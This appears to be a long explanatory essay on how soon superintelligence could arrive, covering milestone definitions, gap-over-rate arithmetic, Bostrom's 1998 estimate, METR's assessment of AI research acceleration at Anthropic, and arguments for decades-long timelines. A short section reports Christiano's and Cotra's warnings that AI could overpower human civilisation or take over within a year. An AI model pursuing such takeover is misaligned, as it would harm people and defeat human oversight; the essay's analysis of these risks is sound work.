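# How soon and how late superintelligence could arrive, and what evidence would narrow the range

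## What is being bounded, and how a bound on time is argued

Superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Estimates of the time until one exists range from about a year to several centuries. At the short end, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, said in late 2026 that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted her and added that even among people who fear AI takeover, the usual view is that such extreme risks are a few years off.

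Much of this spread reflects real disagreement about how AI will develop. Some of it arises because forecasters are predicting different events, or because readers mistake the middle of a forecaster's range for its earliest or latest date.

### Which event the date belongs to

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This early definition is still close to current usage. It leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it has experiences. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation. He used "weak superintelligence" for a mind of roughly human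 ability that merely runs much faster.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, gives a more measurable definition. The same group wrote AI 2027, a much-discussed scenario of very fast AI progress. The model defines a superintelligence as an AI that outperforms the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional.

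Several lower thresholds are often also called superintelligence. "Human-level AI" is the loosest of them, and small changes in wording greatly change the date people forecast for it. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that beat people at every task without help, and 2116 for machines that could take over every human job. The answers are 69 years apart, even though a machine that could do the first could presumably do the second, or nearly. This gap is as much a reason to distrust survey medians as it is to define the threshold carefully.

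"Transformative AI" is defined by its effects on the world. Cotra's 2020 forecast required an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* lists competing definitions, including one that requires AI to do most of the world's full-time jobs or account for more than half of its wages. Many merely competent systems could together meet that definition without any of them being superintelligent, and a superintelligence never used outside its laboratory would not meet it.

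Two thresholds from the AI Futures Project dominate the current argument. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's working test for the second is whether the AI could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" for something close to the second threshold. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes his criterion as "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". All three fall short of superintelligence as defined above.

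The choice of milestone can shift the forecast date by about three years, even within one model and one set of assumptions. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model gave a representative date of May 2031 for an automated coder, an AI able to replace a project's whole coding staff, and July 2034 for superintelligence, as the Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. The gap between the two events is also uncertain. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, estimated at the time a 60% chance that it would be less than three years.

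The project has since moved its dates earlier. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that they gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by the end of 2027. Tadepalli calls this a prediction of superintelligence, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, applies the word even to the superhuman AI researcher. Readers who take "superintelligence in 2027" in the strict sense will therefore think the forecast is bolder than it is.

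Estimates for the thresholds also depend on different evidence. Mowshowitz expects the second to follow the first quickly, since a superhuman researcher would build better AI. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines usually deny this step, because progress outside AI research might have to wait while someone collects data in each field. Measurements of faster AI research bear directly on the first threshold, but they don't settle whether the second would follow quickly.

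### Bounds, medians and intervals

A lower bound is the shortest time that a given argument allows before superintelligence, and an upper bound is the longest. A median is a weaker claim, because it means only that the forecaster thinks superintelligence is equally likely to arrive before or after that date. The ends of an 80% interval, which are the forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles, are not bounds either, because a well-calibrated forecaster expects one event in five to fall outside such intervals.

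Lifland's distribution from December 2025 shows how little a median can convey. He put his 10th percentile at mid-2027, his median at mid-2032 and his 90th percentile at 2085. These dates are for the automated coder, which is where a timeline ends in the project's usage. His 10th percentile is five years before the median, while his 90th is more than fifty years after it.

With a tail that long, the most likely year comes well before the median, which has caused confusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarised the AI 2027 scenario as reaching superintelligence by early 2028. According to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds', expert warns*, the group had built the scenario around 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding. Even then, the group's medians for a superhuman coder, a closely related milestone, were later: 2028 for Daniel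 Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and 2030 for Lifland. The scenario described one plausible fast path and did not set an earliest or latest date.

A ban on AI research, or a collapse of the economy that pays for it, would delay superintelligence. An argument that superintelligence cannot arrive within five years would still hold in either case, but an argument that it must arrive within fifty would not. Every upper bound therefore needs a condition such as "if research continues at something like its present scale". Lifland and colleagues attach one to their 2027 forecast ("assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown"), and Mowshowitz notes that the dates move later if companies or governments agree to pace or pause development. Without such a condition, a forecaster can offer at best a probability. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% probability that artificial general intelligence,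 meaning roughly an AI that can do almost everything, would still not exist in 2050.

Lower bounds could be wrong too, because they assume that developers must cross the gap in question. They would fail if there is a quicker route that nobody has thought of.

### Dividing a gap by a rate

Behind most estimates, including many that never write it down, is one piece of arithmetic:

years = (orders of magnitude still needed) / (orders of magnitude gained per year)

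An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The quantity may be computer speed, the total number of operations in a training run, or that total adjusted for better algorithms. The gap is the difference, in orders of magnitude, between today's value and an anchor, such as the processing power of a brain or, much harder to reach, the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. The rate usually comes from a past trend. A quantity that doubles every year gains 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, and one that doubles every eighteen months gains 0.20.

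Suppose the gap is 10 orders of magnitude. At 0.5 a year it takes 20 years to close, and at 0.1 a year it takes 100. Other gaps and rates give these waiting times, in years:

| Orders of magnitude needed | At 0.1 a year | At 0.3 a year | At 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 17 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 20 |
| 20 | 200 | 67 | 40 |

Because the time is the gap divided by the rate, halving the rate lengthens it as much as doubling the gap. A twofold uncertainty about the rate therefore widens the range of times as much as a twofold uncertainty about the gap. If years of work on the brain narrowed the estimate of the gap from between 5 and 20 to exactly 10, a rate anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 would still leave a range of 20 to 100 years.

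Averaging the possible rates before calculating the wait gives too early an answer. If 0.1 and 0.5 are equally likely, the average rate is 0.3, which suggests 33 years, but the two waiting times, 100 and 20 years, average 60. Slow rates extend the late end of the range much more than fast rates shorten the early end. The rate can also change along the way. Ten years at 0.5 followed by a drop to 0.1 takes 60 years, while a rise to 1.0 after the same ten years takes 15. The AI Futures Project gives a similar slowdown as one reason for the long tail in its distribution, because it expects growth in computing power and in the human research workforce to slow the further out it projects.

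The AI 2027 project's grading of its own scenario is a real case in which the rate of progress changed but the gap to be covered did not. In the scenario, the passage from full coding automation to superintelligence took up the year 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and calculated that at this pace the passage would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The start of 2027 was 21 months after the scenario came out, and 21 divided by 0.65 is 32 months, which gives December 2027. By July 2026, further data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which moves the end of the passage forward to around December 2028.

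Kokotajlo did something similar with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Assuming steady exponential growth and keeping his other settings fixed, he got an arrival date of 2034 for the automated coder. He got 2030 when he used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months.

At the end of 2026, the rate of progress is disputed. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. If that speed-up holds, a gap that would take six years to close at the old rate would take about three, with a plausible range of two to four and a half. Outsiders cannot easily narrow that range because, as Mother Jones reported, Anthropic redacted the most important data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026)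 disputes both the size of the gap and the rate of progress. It argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, with slower growth at OpenAI since June.

### Bostrom's estimate of 1998

Bostrom's paper is an early example of the whole method, and enough time has passed to check much of it. His case for superhuman AI arriving within the first third of this century begins with hardware.

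He used two estimates of the brain's computing power. The upper one multiplies about 10¹¹ neurons by some 5,000 synapses each, about 100 signals a second per synapse and perhaps 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The lower one, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the computing power robot vision needs to do the work of the human retina, then scaled up to the whole brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines to have the required hardware in the 2020s.

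The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, which was 1.8 orders of magnitude short of the lower figure and 4.8 short of the upper. Bostrom took the rate of improvement from Moore's law, which he read as a doubling of processor speed every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, hardware would reach the lower figure in 6 to 9 years and the upper in 16 to 24, close to Bostrom's published dates of 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024. The thousandfold disagreement about the brain moved the date by only 10 to 15 years because hardware was improving so quickly. At 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, it would have moved the date by 30 years.

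He allowed up to another decade for AI researchers to get such machines for their own use. He also doubted that Moore's law was much use for prediction beyond about fifteen years, and his upper-bound dates were further away than that.

Software had no comparable formula. Bostrom proposed copying the brain's basic principles, and offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years for neuroscience to find them, which meant 2012. He thought the job manageable because the cortex is flexible. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that cortex became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the same tissue can learn such different tasks, a few learning rules might account for most of what it does. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, since faster chips would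 speed the AI up, copies could share skills without retraining, and AIs would help design their successors. He thought a ban conceivable as machines neared human level, but doubted that governments could agree on one and enforce it.

The hardware forecasts came true. Bostrom recorded in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure by October 2005, reaching 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory passed Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ in 2018, within the original window. This also met the forecast in his later *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which assumed a more cautious two-year doubling and expected that speed before 2019. Whether either figure is right remains unsettled. The same postscript gave about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for a far more detailed simulation of the whole brain, about 200 times his upper estimate.

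The software forecast was less accurate. By 2012, neuroscience had not shown how to build the software, and today's leading AI systems learn by backpropagation, a training method that Bostrom thought scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons. His claim that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would be short is still untested.

Bostrom's date of 2033 has not yet passed, and he never held it as firmly as readers supposed. In his last postscript, from March 2008, he explained that he had outlined a case for superintelligence by then, that a case against could also be outlined, and that his own probability was below 50%. By Moravec's estimate, supercomputers have had the raw speed of a brain for about 21 years. Bostrom could at most use hardware speed to estimate how early to start looking for superintelligence. He had no measurement of the gap that would remain after that, or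 of how fast it was closing.

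## The case that it is a matter of years

Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a few years believe they can measure how fast AI is approaching it, which Bostrom could not do in 1998. They also believe progress is speeding up, because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building better ones. If they are right, past trends understate how soon developers will reach superintelligence.

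The wait for superintelligence is much shorter if the pace of progress keeps rising than if it rises once and then holds steady. A gap that would take six years to close at the old pace takes three years at a steady double pace, but about 1.6 years if the pace starts at double and then doubles every year. A gap that would take twenty years at the old pace takes ten years in the first case and about three in the second. A forecaster can therefore think the gap is wide and still expect a short wait, provided the pace keeps rising. Whether it does depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next.

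### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most influential evidence that the pace is rising comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

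METR had unusually wide access. According to its summary, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code volumes, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of material it considered too sensitive, and had the right to redact anything non-public from the published version.

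METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is unsure how far this carries over to messier tasks. It based the conclusion mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a statement that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

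Outsiders could not have obtained this number from public models alone. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that there were three such models, which finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October.

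The figure is sensitive to choices about the data. METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean that little had changed. Much depends on where the analyst puts the break between the old trend and the new one. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which looked at Anthropic's index earlier in the year, reports growth of 15.5 points a year before a break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 after it, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, the ratio rises to 4.28. This increase is due to a single model, Mythos Preview, which gained about 8 points in two months, a gain that would have taken six months at the old rate. METR's later data points should make the estimate less dependent on that one gain.

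When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, making its recent growth look steeper than it was, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. The public data don't show which is right, but there is more reason to use 1.4 than 2 for the pace of the whole field.

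### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The forecasts depend on this share because AI that speeds up progress can lead to better AI, which speeds up progress further, while the gains from more staff or computing power last only as long as the company can keep adding them.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. Anthropic's staff describe a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. As Infobae notes, METR treats these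 answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

More careful estimates are lower. In a May 2026 survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that the median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and 3 times as fast. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold increase in value for March 2025, estimated a 2-fold increase for March 2026 and predicted a 2.5-fold increase for March 2027. METR had some doubts about the size of even these numbers. Kwa (2026) used data on code instead of opinions. Anthropic had stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa inferred from this that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The inference assumes that the code is as good as before and no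 wordier, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with it.

Tadepalli objects that computing power for experiments may explain the speed-up. METR's statement about training compute doesn't fully answer this, because a company can run more experiments without training larger models. The staff polls give the objection some support. If researchers got twelve times as much done while the company advanced at only twice its old rate, something other than their working time was limiting progress, and experiments are an obvious candidate.

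METR did see the company's computing records, and it still attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also saw no sign that a shortage of computing power for experiments would halt progress over the next 12 months. However, it acknowledged that causes other than AI could make its estimate too high, and said that its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research. Later forecasts take two numbers from METR, and there is much less public evidence for the 80% than for the doubling.

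### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and of the company's forecasts. An outsider would need this evidence to judge whether progress will keep accelerating.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks. His argument for secrecy is reasonable, but the conclusion is still hard to verify. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of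 fast timelines who said the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who works at METR and takes the danger very seriously, also wanted "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

Mowshowitz thinks the published numbers are only the part of the case that METR had permission to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore can't assume that the full version would be more alarming.

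METR's independence is also a concern. It relies on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead them to restrict its access in future. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

A companion review gives some evidence that METR was willing to contradict its host, Anthropic. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review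 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Statements from other companies support the same conclusion. The personal blog post *2027*, by therandomarchivist, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was getting onto the "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. It also reports that in November OpenAI rated a model called Astra 6.2 "High" for self-improvement. Neither claim includes a measured rate of progress comparable to METR's.

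### Benchmarks and real work

Before METR went into Anthropic, its time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete, were the best-known evidence for short timelines. The newsletter Understanding AI lists the milestones:

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

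The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling about every six months, and eighteenfold in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months. *METR Time Horizons* notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is not limited to coding, also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. This makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the speedup. The post argues that at least one of three readings must be true: AI could max out these benchmarks without becoming generally capable, the fast pace could slow down in 2026 or 2027, or artificial general intelligence is on course for the late 2020s. METR's findings at Anthropic count against a slowdown so far. They are much less informative about the first possibility, because they also rest largely on benchmarks.

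Ramez Naam explores that first possibility in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can grade pass or fail, which favours clean problems over the messy ones common at work, even in computer science. Influential forecasts suggest that by next year AI will complete, alone, tasks that would take a person years, but Naam's records from inside OpenAI and Google fall far short of that. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's extended trend would predict.

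The slower growth affects the forecast more than the shorter tasks do. If real-world horizons stayed at a tenth of benchmark horizons, they would lag by a little over three doublings, or about a year at the recent pace. If they grow more slowly, the lag gets longer with every doubling, and the forecast could be wrong by many years.

Defenders of short timelines have several replies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Anthropic has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that companies have stronger internal models than the public sees and use far more computing power to run them. That explains why outsiders might miss an acceleration, but it doesn't account for the records from inside OpenAI. METR also mentions evidence that growth in Anthropic's index has at times understated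 growth in real-world effects. Finally, the four months from June to October are too short to establish a new growth rate.

A better reply is that both findings can be true. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. An assistant that handles many one-hour tasks well can double a laboratory's pace even if it never completes a month-long project alone. This reconciles Naam's records with METR's estimate, but it is a problem for anyone who expects a superhuman AI researcher soon, because that milestone requires AI to do the long, messy work as well. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. The researchers METR interviewed saw "signs of life", which still falls short of AI being able to replace them.

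### From a doubling of pace to a date

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project converted the report's estimate into dates. Lifland and colleagues first estimated that the acceleration caused by AI alone would bring the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. Two simple calculations from METR's central figures give roughly the same number. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the AI-driven pace is 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1), or 1.8. If it accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, which suits causes whose effects multiply, the pace is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Using the measured 1.9 instead of the rounded 2 gives 1.72 and 1.67.

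Under the logarithmic reading, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to AI-driven speed-ups of about 1.2 to 2.4. We would learn little from the lower speed-up, since the project also tried out a value of 1.2 for May 2026.

AI progress needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, so extra labour alone raises the pace by less than the labour increases. A 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress therefore implies that AI is adding well over 70% to researchers' useful work. By the project's calculation, that speed-up also puts the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

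Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold AI-driven speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line growth in AI's "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's contribution per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
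| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported gains to researchers | Mid-2028 |

Research taste here means skill at choosing which experiments to run. Another method, a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, predicts superintelligence itself in about a year if improvements in AI software can sustain an acceleration without more hardware. It would put the superhuman researcher in 2027.

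The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods draw on METR's report or Anthropic's figures, and an error in those would move several dates together. The latest date and one version of the estimate based on index points rely on self-reports, which the project says may be too optimistic. On the other hand, several of the simple trends leave out any further speed-up from automation, and if there is one, their dates are too late.

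The February date has a different weakness. It is based only on the simulated futures that match METR's estimate, and very few do. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive set of assumptions, Kokotajlo's, had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Either something rare has happened or the model is wrong. The project suspects the model is wrong but has not worked out where. Requiring the simulations to also match an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.2 times in May moves the date later, because it makes the recent growth look less steep.

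All the project's forecasters nonetheless concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

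Mowshowitz shares much of their outlook but is more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if there were no slowdown and still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

### How far the forecasts have moved

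The project's dates moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The milestones changed too, so the rows below are not strictly comparable:

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
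| November 2026 | All forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Automating a company's coding is easier than replacing its researchers. If Lifland now expects AI to replace the researchers in 2027, his date for automated coding must be at least four and a half years earlier than it was in December 2025. His central forecast is now about the same as his 10th percentile was then.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter than before. But they had become dissatisfied with forecasting from time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards. They preferred to forecast from how much AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up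 factor, estimate how long the result takes to double, and extend the trend until it reaches the level that an automated coder would provide.

Their other substitute was revenue, which has the advantage of reflecting customers' judgement rather than test designers'. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. The growth rate could have risen without either OpenAI or Anthropic speeding up, because OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises.

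Large revisions are to be expected from forecasters who take new evidence seriously, and the November revision followed an observation that was very unlikely under their model. But a central date that can move by more than four years within one year could move back just as far. An AI-driven speed-up nearer 1.2 than 1.7 would remove much of the reason for the latest change.

### Christiano and Cotra

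In November, Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, gave warnings that were more about danger than dates. He saw a "reasonable chance" that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mowshowitz reports that in a podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano also described a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until safety and security are much better.

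Cotra remarked that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. If AI passes through the feedback loop of AI improving AI, she expects the resulting systems to develop new weapons very quickly and to overpower human civilisation very easily in a conflict. She also judged, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

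These statements are less specific about superintelligence than they first appear. A disaster of the kind Christiano described might not require a system that beats the best humans at virtually everything. Cotra was describing what a naive reading of some of the evidence implies, which is weaker than a forecast. Mother Jones points out that the people who issue such warnings form a small world (Christiano and Cotra are married), so their agreement shouldn't count as several independent judgements. Both know the field well, so their alarm is a reason to look hard at the evidence, but it adds no new measurement of the gap or the rate.

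### The shortest time the data support

Tadepalli's main objection, that faster AI research is not in itself evidence of superintelligence, applies to all of this evidence. METR measured a rate, but neither its estimate nor the index behind it shows how many points away superintelligence is. Doubling the pace would halve the time remaining, but that time would still be unknown.

Those who expect superintelligence soon reply that they don't need to know how much more progress it requires. They only need to forecast when AI will surpass the best human researchers, a milestone that is closer and easier to relate to present trends. After that, they argue, AI will do the remaining research itself, much faster than people could. This is coherent, but it makes the date of superintelligence depend on what happens after a milestone that nobody has reached. METR's data cover a period in which people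 still directed the research and AI helped them, so they can't show how fast research would go without people.

Among published methods, the filtered model gives the earliest central date for the superhuman AI researcher, February 2027, which is three months after the forecast. The trend-based methods give between eight months and about a year and a half. For superintelligence itself, the shortest time based on an explicit calculation is about a year. That calculation comes from Davidson's toy model and holds only if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

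None of these is a lower bound, which would need a step that developers cannot skip and a minimum time for that step. Training is one candidate for such a step. Anthropic finished three models between July and October, or about one every six weeks. If superintelligence needed five more generations at that pace, it would take roughly seven months to arrive. But nobody knows how many generations it needs, developers can improve a model between training runs, and AI might shorten the runs.

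The need for data from outside AI research is a more promising candidate, because the date of superintelligence depends on the slowest fields. Some of them may require experiments on living things, or years of watching how decisions turn out. No published estimate gives a minimum for that wait, and an AI might learn enough from existing records to avoid much of it. No one has worked out a case for a time shorter than a year, but the data don't rule one out.

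## The case that it will take decades

Forecasters who expect superintelligence to take decades can accept that AI progress sped up in 2026. But they doubt that the pace can last, because companies reached it by increasing computing power and spending far faster than the world economy grows. They also think that some abilities a superintelligence needs depend on data and experience that accumulate slowly, however many chips a company owns.

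### Inputs that cannot keep growing at this rate

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post on how long superintelligence could take without any new breakthrough, describes a roughly thousandfold increase in available computing power between 2022 and 2027, or about fourfold a year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, and takeoff is the rapid rise to superintelligence that might follow.) The post forecasts somewhat slower growth from 2028 and much slower growth from about 2032.

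Money is one limit on how fast AI can advance. By one estimate, companies now build about a trillion dollars' worth of AI data centres a year. If that doubled every year, it would pass 100 trillion dollars, roughly the world's annual output, within seven years. Revenue can't keep growing at recent rates for long either. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue growth at 8,400%, or 85-fold a year. At that rate, a company's annual revenue would go from 30 billion dollars to more than the world's annual output within two years. Both growth rates have to slow, although spending could still grow fast for several more years.

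The other limit is chips. Transistors no longer shrink much, so each new generation of chips does only a little more work per unit of power. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and newer processes need more passes through them for each silicon wafer. On this argument, the computing power made each year will grow little faster than the number of EUV machines. Around 2032, owners will also start retiring old chips fast enough to offset much of the new production.

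Commenters on the post disputed this. One pointed out that Nvidia has planned better chips, packaging and memory through 2028, though they expected its gains to be somewhat smaller than in the past. The same commenter said that the chipmaker TSMC has a strong incentive to avoid repeating its recent shortage of factory space, and that Google and China are developing their own chips. These are good reasons to think that one company's mistake wouldn't delay the whole field. They are a weaker answer to the point about EUV machines, because Google's chips need those machines as much as Nvidia's do.

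A slowdown of this kind can delay superintelligence by decades. At 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, developers would close a gap of 5 orders of magnitude in about 8 years. Suppose, for illustration, that growth instead drops to 0.3 a year for five years and to 0.1 after that. The first five years would cover 1.5 orders of magnitude and the remaining 3.5 would take another 35 years, so closing the same gap would take 40 years.

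Better algorithms might make up for the missing chips. According to the post, a breakthrough could come at any moment, and today's computing power is already enough to exploit one. One commenter is more doubtful about ordinary progress and attributes more than 90% of algorithmic improvement to growth in computing power. Another replied that this argument is old and partly convincing, but weaker than it looks when checked against the data. If the 90% figure is right, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too. The case for decades is much weaker if algorithms can improve on a fixed stock of chips.

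### Abilities that need slow data

Companies have made the fastest progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where they had plenty of examples and a program could check the answers. Running a business or managing staff for a year offers neither, because the outcome takes a long time to appear, few people record the decisions that led to it, and nobody can grade it automatically. Some tasks of this kind would count towards superintelligence, since they are cognitive work at which the best humans excel.

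The forum post adds another reason present systems would learn such things slowly. An AI model can produce text at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, but under present methods it acquires deep new skills only when its developers train the next model, which takes weeks to months. A person who starts an unfamiliar job, by contrast, improves from day to day.

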